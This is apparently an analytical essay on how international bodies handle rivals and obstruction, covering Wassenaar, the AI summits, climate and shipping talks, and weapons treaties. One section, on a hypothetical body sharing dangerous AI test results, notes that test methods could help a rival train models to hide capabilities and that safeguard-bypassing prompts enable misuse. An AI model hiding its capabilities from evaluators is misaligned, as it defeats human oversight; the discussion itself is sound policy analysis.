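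The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) describes how Russia joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States opposed Russia's entry while Russia was selling arms to Iran, but other COCOM members would not start the new body without Russia. In June 1995 Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to finish existing deliveries by the end of 1999. In exchange, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States supported Russia as a founding member. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia was welcomed in September 1995, three months before the founding agreement, and the body began work in 1996. China was not invited, because of its arms exports to Iran and Pakistan.

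Russia did not keep the promise. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) reports that Russia sold Iran about $200 million of weapons between 1996 and 1999, missed the deadline and then announced that it would withdraw from the pledge on 1 December 2000. The State Department still thought the deal had limited the number and quality of weapons reaching Iran. But Russia had made its promise to the United States, in a confidential document, so it did not lose its seat for breaking it. A condition of entry has little force once a member has joined unless the member can lose its seat for violating it.

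The Congressional Research Service account only partly supports blaming Russia for the new body's weakness. COCOM's members had agreed to give up their veto over one another's exports in November 1993, before Russia was involved. Only the United States wanted members to give advance notice of arms sales, and France, Germany and Russia opposed the idea. Russia's role in weakening the body is clearer in December 1999, when Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked an American package that would have made reporting stricter and banned members from selling goods that another member had refused to sell.

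After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could still agree on controls for older technologies but stalled on new ones. Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* reports that members submitted 105 proposals that year and agreed on new entries for submarine motors and supersonic flight. In 2023 Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technologies, and the Dutch trade minister expected it to block controls on chip-making equipment too. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, Russia vetoed several additions in 2025, which led more governments to adopt those controls on their own.

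Members continued to exchange information about arms transfers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras and ceramic composites. Even the talks that failed had some value because, according to SIPRI, members discussed quantum computers and semiconductors there before imposing national controls on them.

The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials and has never included Russia, offers a rough comparison with the missile and nuclear groups, which do include it. In 2022 the Australia Group condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and added four marine toxins to its lists. The missile and nuclear groups could not agree on a public statement that year or the next. They also had trouble finding chairs because few candidates were acceptable to Russia, and for a time Brazil chaired both.

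Wassenaar avoided the first problem because its chair issues the annual statement alone, a safeguard that any consensus body could copy. The four groups differ less on their control lists. Brockmann and Héau found incremental updates in all of them, and Brockmann attributes some of the delay to the difficulty of defining a fast-changing technology before the definition becomes obsolete. An AI body would face the same difficulty even without Russian obstruction.

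Removing Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement would require consensus, so Russia itself would have to agree. WorldECR (2024) reports that American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", either by excluding Russia or by carrying on without it. Neither had happened by the end of 2025, when Russia was still listed as a member.

### China at the AI summits

The AI summits have had several different memberships in three years. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. The next day Britain held a smaller session, without China, on testing models before release.

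| Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley session on government testing, 2023 | Took part | Absent |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
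| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed |

The two documents that both the United States and China signed commit them to very little. This does not show that China's presence weakened the Bletchley text, because the United States refused to sign the Paris text, which was no more binding. But each group that agreed to work on testing or thresholds left China out.

The network of AI safety institutes grew from the group that discussed testing at Bletchley. Its ten members are that group minus Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. When the network formed in 2024, China had no official counterpart to these institutes. Around the Paris summit in February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to fill that role. The network still has no Chinese member, so the lack of a counterpart was probably not the main obstacle.

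### Three memberships for safety standards

An early proposal was to use several memberships at once. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three groups that might write standards for advanced AI on how quickly each could respond to change, how widely others would accept its work, and how much expertise it would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
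|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global, through the existing standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements. The low score for global responsiveness is the best supported, because the main international committee on AI standards had 39 participating members and typically revises a standard only every five years.

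The middle option is the most interesting for rivals. The paper predicts that China would hesitate to join a forum full of American allies, and suggests that the two countries' institutes could instead work with each other separately. It proposes incident plans because they might build trust without requiring the two governments to share values. It identifies American suspicion of China's role in standard-setting as the main barrier. It also expresses hope for political backing in the run-up to the Paris summit, but the two governments did not sign the same statement there.

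Giving safety thresholds to the Seoul group is harder to defend. Like-minded states would agree on a threshold sooner. The paper expresses hope that others would then copy it, but acknowledges that China might reject the process as illegitimate. Standards are usually voluntary, so a rival could decline to apply the threshold and release its models first.

The debate has since turned to what happens when each side has its own body. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, collects views on the organization (WAICO). Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warns that WAICO could make China's approach seem normal to its members, who would then promote it elsewhere. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO may mostly repackage help that China already gives to developing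 countries. But she thinks it could also improve safety if it encouraged better testing, because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than their Western equivalents.

WAICO also weakens the case for starting with a small membership. The argument is that outsiders will join later because the founders have something they want. But a government that can get models and training from Shanghai has less reason to accept terms written in San Francisco, and the same is true in reverse.

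### A body that shares dangerous test results

Suppose a government institute finds that a new model can write working attacks on the software that runs power grids. It wants to warn other governments, including a strategic rival. What it should share depends on which part of the result is in question.

| Part of the result | What a rival could do with it | Who might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed a danger threshold | Check its own models; learn that the capability is within reach | All members, rivals included |
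| The test method | Test its own models; train them to hide the capability | All members, with the most hazardous tasks removed |
| The prompts that got past the safeguards | Misuse the model until the developer fixes it | Trusted members first, others after the fix |
| The attack code | Use it | The developer and the operators at risk |

A rival's presence also affects what everyone else puts in. Say ten institutes share 20 findings each a year, so that each receives 180 from the others. A rival joins and contributes 15, but the original ten now hold back a fraction *w* of their own findings. Each of them receives

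180 × (1 − *w*) + 15,

which is less than 180 if *w* is greater than 15/180, or about 8%. Fairly mild caution would leave the original members worse off.

Findings differ in value, and the sum counts them all equally. One warning about an unreleased Chinese model could be worth more than a hundred reports on models that Western institutes can already test. But China would be least willing to share that warning, and the British institute can test Chinese models with downloadable weights without China's membership.

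If a rival stays out of a group that shares test results, the group loses only what that rival would have contributed. Ten friendly institutes can therefore usefully exchange results without China, even though their governments could not rely on a limit that Chinese developers were free to ignore.

Splitting the two functions would require a state outside the inner group to accept limits based on tests it had not seen, and it would have good reason to suspect that its competitors had chosen the threshold to suit their own companies. The inner group could publish enough of the method for each government to repeat the tests on its own models. This would give rivals some help in hiding capabilities, but the inner group would have to accept that if it wanted them to believe the results.

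A treaty on limits and a group that exchanges test results would also need different rules on observers and removal. In talks about limits, a rival with an observer's seat can follow the argument but cannot block a decision. In a group that exchanges test results, the same seat would give it nearly everything a member gets, because the documents matter much more than the vote. Suspension comes too late in such a group, since a suspended member keeps whatever it has already read. The group therefore needs strict checks at entry, while the treaty needs a suspension rule that takes away a member's vote but leaves the limits and inspections in force.

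## Spoilers: telling obstruction from disagreement

When a member blocks a decision, the others have to work out why before they respond. A concession may win over a government with a real complaint, but not one that wants the talks to fail. Diplomats often call the latter a spoiler, a term borrowed from research on civil wars.

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), by the political scientist Stephen Stedman, defines spoilers as leaders and factions who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. It classifies spoilers by how far their aims can change and recommends a main response to each type.

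| Type | Aims | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | A fixed demand, such as a share of power or safety for its followers | Inducement: meet the demand |
| Greedy | Demands that grow when pressing them is cheap and shrink when it is costly | Socialisation: set standards of conduct, then reward or punish the faction by them |
| Total | All the power, with no interest in compromise | Coercion: threaten or use force, or go ahead without the faction |

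The Mozambican rebel group Renamo kept to the peace partly because donors paid for it to become a political party. In Angola, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi lost the 1992 election and went back to war, and further UN concessions did not stop him. Concessions would have been the right response if his demands had been limited. The main weakness of the scheme is that it was much easier to see afterwards what type of spoiler he was.

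### From civil wars to standing bodies

In a standing body, a spoiler has to be defined by its purpose, as a member that uses its position to stop or damage a process, not to improve its terms. Violence can't be the test, because members don't use it against one another in meetings. Objecting can't be the test either, because under consensus it is a right that the other members gave the objecting state. GSDRC's *peace building and spoilers* uses a broader definition, which covers any tactics that actively seek to hinder or delay a settlement. That is too wide for a consensus body, where every serious objection causes delay. The same summary argues that imposed or badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling, which probably also applies to states that had no part in writing a body's rules.

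Peace processes also have what Stedman called custodians, outsiders such as UN mediators who judge the factions' conduct and may have money or troops to back their judgement. In a standing body, the judges are the chair and the other members, most of whom have a stake in the dispute and can call a rival a spoiler to avoid its arguments. No one can coerce the United States or China as peacekeepers might coerce a militia.

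*International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) adds two distinctions. A spoiler may be inside or outside an agreement, and the problem may lie with its leader, its followers, or both. Hungary's vetoes in the EU looked much like a leader's problem, since its conduct changed after a new government took office. It is also safer to classify a state's conduct on one issue than the state itself. Pakistan, for example, blocks one disarmament treaty in Geneva and campaigns for another.

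### Three reasons for blocking a decision

Stedman's types classify factions by how much they want. In a standing body, it is more useful to classify objections by what would end them: a change to the text, a concession on another issue, or nothing at all.

| Reason for blocking | Signs | How an observer could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The state objects on the merits | It gives the same reason for years, the reason fits its known interests, and it names a change that would satisfy it | It may name a change that it knows the others cannot accept |
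| It is trading its consent for an unrelated gain | The complaint has little to do with the text, comes shortly before a deadline, and ends once the state gets something else | The two matters may really be linked, or a private payment may look like persuasion |
| It wants the process to fail | It raises new objections after others meet the old ones, blocks routine business, and offers no text of its own | A concession may have exposed a new flaw, a new government may have taken office, or the state may want the same talks in another forum |

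Pakistan's refusal to negotiate on fissile material fits the first row, and Hungary's threats over the frozen Russian assets fit the second. Russia's fights over observers at the autonomous-weapons talks show several signs from the third row, although Russia eventually accepted a mandate.

One sign is rarely enough. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that one in five objecting states wants the talks to fail. Such a state raises a new objection after a concession 80% of the time. A state with a sincere complaint does so 30% of the time, because new wording brings new problems. After one new objection, the chance that the state wants failure is

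(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%.

After a second new objection, if the two are independent, it is 64%. These figures are invented, but with similar ones, a chair who gave up after the first new objection would be wrong more than half the time.

A better way to tell obstruction from disagreement is to offer the objector exactly what it asks for. A state that wants the talks to fail then has to find another reason to object or let the text pass. Each test requires a concession, though, and a state that withholds consent to win concessions may learn to ask for more. In AI talks, the test would also take time, and delay suits a state that wants no limits.

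### Shipping: no veto, so the pressure moved to the voters

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can adopt rules by vote. Its net-zero framework would set a standard for marine fuel and put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Formal adoption needed a two-thirds majority of the voting parties to the relevant treaty annex, so neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia, the most prominent opponents, could block it alone.

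On 10 October 2025, a week before the expected vote, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation jointly threatened governments that supported the framework. They listed possible bans on those countries' ships in American ports, extra port fees, visa restrictions on crews, commercial penalties and sanctions on individual officials. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

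| | Approve the draft, April 2025 | Adjourn for a year, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 63 | 57 |
| Against | 16 | 49 |
| Abstained | 24 | 21 |
| Supporters of the framework, as a share of votes cast for or against | 80% | 46% |

The motion to adjourn would have tied if four of the 57 states that supported it had voted against it. Opponents of the framework needed only a simple majority to postpone the decision, while supporters needed two thirds to adopt it. The 49 states that voted against adjourning could have adopted the framework against as many as 24 votes, so it might have passed if most of the 57 had abstained. This is a rough guide, since more states could vote on adjourning than on adopting.

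It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that governments delayed the decision under pressure from the United States. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained although the EU supported the framework, plausibly because they feared American port fees. China supported the draft in April but voted for the delay in October, and visa rules for sailors are unlikely to have changed its position.

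The framework did not recover in 2026. It came through a September round largely intact despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers (Schuler 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But the next working group ended without a text, and several delegations now argued that mandatory contributions fell outside the treaty annex. On 30 November, the IMO extended its ordinary committee meeting to Friday 4 December, the day it had reserved for the vote (Ship & Bunker 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*), and the adjourned session never reconvened.

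Members left London with an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the measures they had agreed before. Members will negotiate it in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His point is fair, because a carbon price needs flag states and ports to apply it. Still, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries backed the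 core design and a handful thwarted it. By waiting for those few, the IMO gave them much of the power they would have had under a consensus rule.

By the signs in the table, the United States was objecting on the merits, since it opposed any mandatory price and proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. The late argument about the treaty annex looks more like an attempt to make the talks fail, though it could be legally sound. Knowing why a state objects is not enough to predict how it will act, because a government with a sincere complaint can still threaten everyone who disagrees.

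Under consensus, the United States could simply have objected. Without a veto, it had to win over or frighten enough voters, which it did. An AI body with majority voting should expect the same pressure on the governments least able to resist it, because the United States and China control chips and models that most other members want. A secret ballot would make it harder to punish those governments for their votes, but it would also hide the votes from their own parliaments and publics.

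### Antalya: who refused what

The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on how to vote on matters of substance. Draft rules for their first conference, in 1995, included a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed it (Sarfraz, 2026, *How consensus became a veto on climate action*). The rules are still a draft, so the parties decide by consensus.

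Their thirty-first conference, COP31, met in Antalya in November 2026. Turkey held the presidency and Australia ran the negotiations, including drafting the texts. The main political text, the "Antalya Pact", began on 16 November as 144 paragraphs that listed everyone's priorities without choosing among them. Three days later the presidency cut it to 80 paragraphs and removed every mention of fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *Second draft ‘cover decision’ at COP31* (2026). The final version, which came out early on Sunday 22 November, set a goal for capturing carbon emissions and still did not mention fossil fuels.

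The pact failed that afternoon. *The Pacific COP that wasn't* (Goodfellow, 2026) lists the objectors as the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize. Goodfellow campaigns for voting at the conferences, but the list is consistent with other reports. The participants disagree about which side caused the failure.

- **The oil exporters** blame the EU. The head of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, wrote that Saudi Arabia, Russia and others "were not the Parties that walked out", as BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026) reports.
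- **The EU side** blames the oil exporters. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, said that "some oil states" had hijacked the conference. Negotiators told Reuters that the Saudi position never moved: no mention of fossil fuels, and support for carbon capture (MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026)).
- **The Turkish president of the conference**, Murat Kurum, named the EU's focus on fossil fuels as a key obstacle, along with disputes over climate finance.
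- **Third World Network**, a group that argues for developing countries' interests, says the EU threatened to walk out and pushed many of them beyond what they could accept (Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

*A billion tonnes of carbon capture made the draft* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports the account of Australia's minister, Chris Bowen, that the EU and others insisted on keeping the words on fossil fuels and Saudi Arabia insisted that they "must be out". Each side preferred no pact to the other's pact. Under consensus, the side whose wording is in the chair's last draft can stay silent, while the other side has to object in public. If the presidency had put fossil fuels back in, Saudi Arabia would probably have objected instead, even with every country's position unchanged. Who formally objected in Antalya is therefore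 better evidence of who influenced the draft than of who was obstructing.

Negotiators from several regions complained of that influence, saying Saudi officials had regular access to the presidency while other groups' meetings were cancelled. The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment.

The numbers are also disputed. In a letter to the presidency backed by around 130 countries, the EU's allies said that any deal must mention the transition away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung reply that groups totalling more than 100 developing countries did not support the request. The convention has 198 parties, so the two counts overlap by more than thirty. This may be partly because the EU's allies asked for a mention, while Chatterjee and Kung describe a demand for a "roadmap". Some governments may also have signed a letter that their own negotiating group opposed. A vote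 would have settled the question, but perhaps not in the EU's favour, since a two-thirds majority would have required 132 votes if every state had voted.

Press reports called Saudi Arabia a spoiler, and CNA's *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) pointed to its growing reliance on oil as the economy shrinks. That reliance suggests the objection was sincere, since the wording threatens the country's main income. Saudi Arabia has also opposed such wording for decades and was ready to accept a pact that left it out. The stronger evidence of spoiling comes from earlier talks. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher whom Sarfraz interviewed, describes a "just say no" approach in which delegations refuse proposals, delay discussion, or claim to lack time or instructions. She adds that Saudi Arabia could not obstruct if China and India were completely opposed.

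### The attempt to allow voting

Changing the rule is hard because the parties can adopt rules of procedure only by consensus. But the convention itself allows three quarters of those voting to amend it as a last resort, and since 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed adding a voting rule that way. The proposal has to reach the agenda first, and on 9 November 2026 the parties again adopted an agenda that held it "in abeyance", which means they do not discuss it.

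A separate discussion of how the conference takes decisions made little more progress. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow 2026) records that Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, asked for a working group on voting options, and the Arab Group opposed it. A group of countries that includes Mexico and Switzerland wanted to adopt the draft rules, including the voting rule. The first draft of the pact offered consultations and a dialogue in June 2027, but called the process "consensus based" (Goodfellow). The offer lapsed when the pact failed, and the parties carried the decision-making item over to next year.

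Panama had announced beforehand that it would object to any decision that did not open a path to simple-majority voting when consensus failed. Outwardly, this resembles a state trading its consent for an unrelated gain, and a government that disliked Panama's aims could easily have called it a spoiler.

Countries defend consensus for reasons beyond protecting oil. Sarfraz reports that Saudi Arabia, India, China and others see consensus as a matter of sovereignty, and fear that a majority of developed countries could rewrite obligations or attach conditions to climate finance. Developed countries are too few to form a majority on their own, since only about forty of the parties count as developed under the convention. The fear is more plausible if small states that depend on aid vote with their donors, and the shipping vote suggests that governments do consider what a powerful state might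 do to them when they vote.

### Procedural tactics and what works against them

| Tactic | Counter-measure | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting over the agenda | Decide procedure by majority vote | Good: the Security Council has outvoted both Russia and China |
| Fighting over the agenda, where no vote is possible | Start on agreed items while the chair consults on the rest | Some, from COP30 |
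| Contesting observers' rights | Let observers in unless a third of members object | Some on admission, none on speaking time |
| Claiming to have no instructions | Set a deadline that ends in a vote | Good in the chemical-weapons body; little under consensus |
| Putting text in brackets | Replace it with a single text from the chair | Mixed |
| Holding finished items hostage to a package | Adopt each item separately | Some, from Antalya |
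| Moving to adjourn | Require the same majority as for adoption | Untested |

Agenda fights can take up a whole session, as Russia's did at the climate talks in June 2013. Before COP30, in Brazil in 2025, groups and countries proposed eight additional items, according to IISD's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). The presidency kept several contested topics off the agenda and consulted on them separately. IISD's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025) shows substantive negotiations starting on the second day. Keeping the contested topics off the agenda saved time but settled none of them. The group that includes Mexico and Switzerland has since proposed a threshold for adding new items and an expiry date for items held in abeyance, but the parties have tried neither.

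The rule on observers comes from the climate convention, which admits a qualified organisation unless at least a third of the parties present object. A single government therefore cannot exclude a campaign group or the EU, though it might be able to under consensus. The dispute in the autonomous-weapons talks, however, was over observers' turn to speak, which the convention does not guarantee.

Falsely claiming **missing instructions** is the easiest tactic to use and the hardest to prove, because a small foreign ministry may really need a week to read a text that arrived overnight. Sending the text out early removes that excuse. After that, a deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. The chemical-weapons treaty's 24-hour deferral works because a vote follows, and a delegate who still has no instructions abstains. Under consensus, that delegate can still object, so the chair has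 to contact a minister directly.

A single text drafted by the chair worked in the chemical-weapons talks in 1992, when both superpowers wanted the treaty. In Antalya the presidency used the same method but left out the one subject that the EU and its allies had said they would not give up, and the text failed. The method removes the brackets around disputed wording, but the dispute then shifts to whoever drafts the text. The co-chairs of the UN's AI Dialogue will face that problem in May 2027, when they have to seek governments' agreement on a text for the first time.

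Adopting items separately limited the damage when the pact failed in Antalya. The parties still adopted decisions on adaptation, support for workers in the energy transition, and other matters in the closing session, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls some of them fairly limited or procedural. In the expert group on autonomous weapons, by contrast, nothing in the text is agreed until everything is. An AI body that adopted its test methods separately from its limits on developers could keep publishing the methods while the limits stayed blocked. Supporters of the limits would lose some leverage, because a state that wants only the methods would no longer have to accept the limits to get them.

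## Work-arounds: other forums and side agreements among fewer states

When a body is deadlocked, states that want a decision can move the issue to a forum with a different decision rule, as Canada did in 1996 when it invited governments to write a landmine ban outside the consensus talks in Geneva. A few states can also make a minilateral side agreement on a matter that a larger body has failed to settle. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan did this in 2023, when they coordinated limits on sales of chip-making machines to China.

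Four questions help to judge whether a work-around succeeded:

1. Did states adopt anything?
2. Did the states that had blocked a decision change their conduct?
3. Did the members keep their commitments?
4. What happened to the original body?

### Three arms treaties written elsewhere

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 and sign a ban. Austria supplied a draft, and states negotiated the final text in Oslo over three weeks in September 1997. Only governments that had publicly endorsed a ban could participate fully, and the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a longer transition, and did not sign after the other states refused.

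Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. When the CCW's parties met in November 2006, they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on these weapons, and Norway announced its own process as the meeting ended.

The Arms Trade Treaty forbids members to export arms that they know would be used for genocide or certain other grave crimes, and requires them to weigh the risk of lesser abuses. A UN conference negotiated it by consensus, so Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text when they objected on 28 March 2013. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly and won a vote there five days later.

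| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Arms trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where consensus failed | CCW, 1996 | CCW, 2006 | UN conference, March 2013 |
| New forum | Conferences of willing states | Conferences of willing states | UN General Assembly |
| Text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 | April 2013, by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 | December 2014 |
| Parties in 2026 | About 160 | About 110 | About 115 |
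| United States, China, Russia | All outside | All outside | China joined in 2020 |
| Withdrawals | Five, in 2025 and 2026 | Lithuania, 2025 | None |

Supporters took about sixteen months after talks failed in Geneva to agree on a landmine treaty text, and about eighteen months to agree on one for cluster munitions. By contrast, the CCW has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. But the supporters moved quickly partly because they kept out the governments that disagreed, so a harder test of this approach is what those governments did afterwards.

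The record on landmines is mixed. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines has almost stopped, and the number of producing countries fell from about fifty to about a dozen. The United States has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. These changes are only partly due to the treaty, because Congress had already halted American exports in 1992. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine.

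Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016 as orders fell, but from 2023 Washington sent Ukraine large numbers from its stocks. Russia and Ukraine are not parties to the treaty, and both have fired them. It seems that a treaty can make a weapon embarrassing to sell or use in peacetime, even for governments that never joined, but that the embarrassment matters little once a government thinks it needs the weapon to win a war.

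The three states that blocked the Arms Trade Treaty are still outside it, and one of them, North Korea, has since become one of Russia's main suppliers of shells. China abstained in the 2013 vote and joined in 2020. By then the Trump administration had disowned the US signature, so joining was an easy way for China to look more responsible than the United States. There is little sign that membership has changed what China sells.

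### Members' promises, and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Members have mostly done what the two weapon bans required. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled landmines, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed every cluster munition they had declared. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG. The Arms Trade Treaty has a weaker record because it leaves each exporter to judge the risk of a sale. Britain and France, both parties to the treaty, kept arming Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

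The worst damage to the landmine treaty came from members that had complied with it for years. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) records that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, with Poland's withdrawal, the last, taking effect on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon Russia was using nearby. They left lawfully, since the treaty requires only six months' notice.

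Ukraine could not withdraw in this way, because a state at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. It declared the treaty "suspended" instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Global Rift. A clause meant to keep members from leaving when they are most tempted to therefore led to an open breach by a country that most other members sympathise with.

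Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production of antipersonnel mines. The figure also covers unexploded shells and bombs, which the landmine treaty does not regulate, so it is a poor measure of how well the treaty works.

About 160 states remain in the mine ban treaty, and most have no hostile neighbour that uses mines. The five withdrawals are still a serious warning for any treaty that leaves out strategic rivals. A member can tolerate a rival outside the treaty while war seems unlikely, but its view may change within months, as Finland's did after about eighty years without a war on its border. A short notice period then lets the member leave quickly.

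### What comes next for autonomous weapons

After the CCW conference of November 2026, governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can work within the new mandate until 2028, ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, or organise their own conferences, as Canada and Norway did.

The Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023, and its requests have become more pointed.

| Year | Main request | First Committee (for, against, abstained) | Full Assembly |
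|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | Finish the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163, 5, 9 | Normally votes in December |

All UN members sit on the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does. In its latest vote, on 29 October 2026, the committee outvoted the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had not voted against the 2023 or 2024 texts. The United Nations record for 2023 lists India and Russia among the opponents, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against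 the 2024 text.

These majorities are larger than the support for leaving Geneva, because the 2026 resolution asks the CCW to negotiate. A government can vote for that and still insist on the CCW's consensus rule. Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules at the November conference, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some sixty others favour negotiations but may not want a binding result, or may want one only if the major military powers take part. Even the countries keenest to negotiate have said they prefer to stay. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

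The Assembly has already provided a second forum for talks, though it gave that forum no power to decide anything. Its 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York, open to campaign groups as well as governments (Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). At the May 2025 consultations, many states asked for a treaty, and the UN Secretary-General and the head of the Red Cross repeated their call for a binding ban by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

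To go further, the Assembly could call a negotiating conference and let it vote. A conference it called on nuclear weapons adopted a ban in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. A 2025 vote suggests that a treaty on military AI could face the same difficulty. A general resolution on military AI passed the First Committee by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A narrower one demanded human control over AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and the full Assembly adopted it by only 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' list of the nine opponents includes six states with nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

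A conference of willing states would need organisers, and four of the seven countries that led the push for a protocol in Geneva (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had helped Norway run the cluster-munitions process. Tariq Rauf, the former nuclear-agency official, told Deen that a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to act if the CCW produces little. Løvold thinks governments serious about such rules must use another forum now.

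Norway's experience suggests that supporters need not choose between the CCW and a separate treaty, since the CCW kept discussing cluster munitions while willing states wrote their own treaty. Doing both takes up small delegations' time and money, but supporters would have their own text by 2028 if the Geneva talks failed again.

The effect of such a treaty is less certain. Governments with a hostile neighbour may not join, or may later leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five countries that left the landmine treaty, abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, as did Ukraine. A treaty among the remaining states could still restrict exports and set a standard for judging outsiders, but it would do little to restrain the armies closest to using the weapons.

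### Eleven states watch North Korea

Six months after Russia's veto ended the UN panel on North Korea sanctions, eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These states did not need a UN vote, because any government may publish what it knows.

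The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. It described Russian ships carrying up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition out of North Korea in 2024, and more than 11,000 North Korean soldiers going to Russia. In October, a second report covered North Korean cryptocurrency theft and North Koreans' use of false names to get remote computing jobs.

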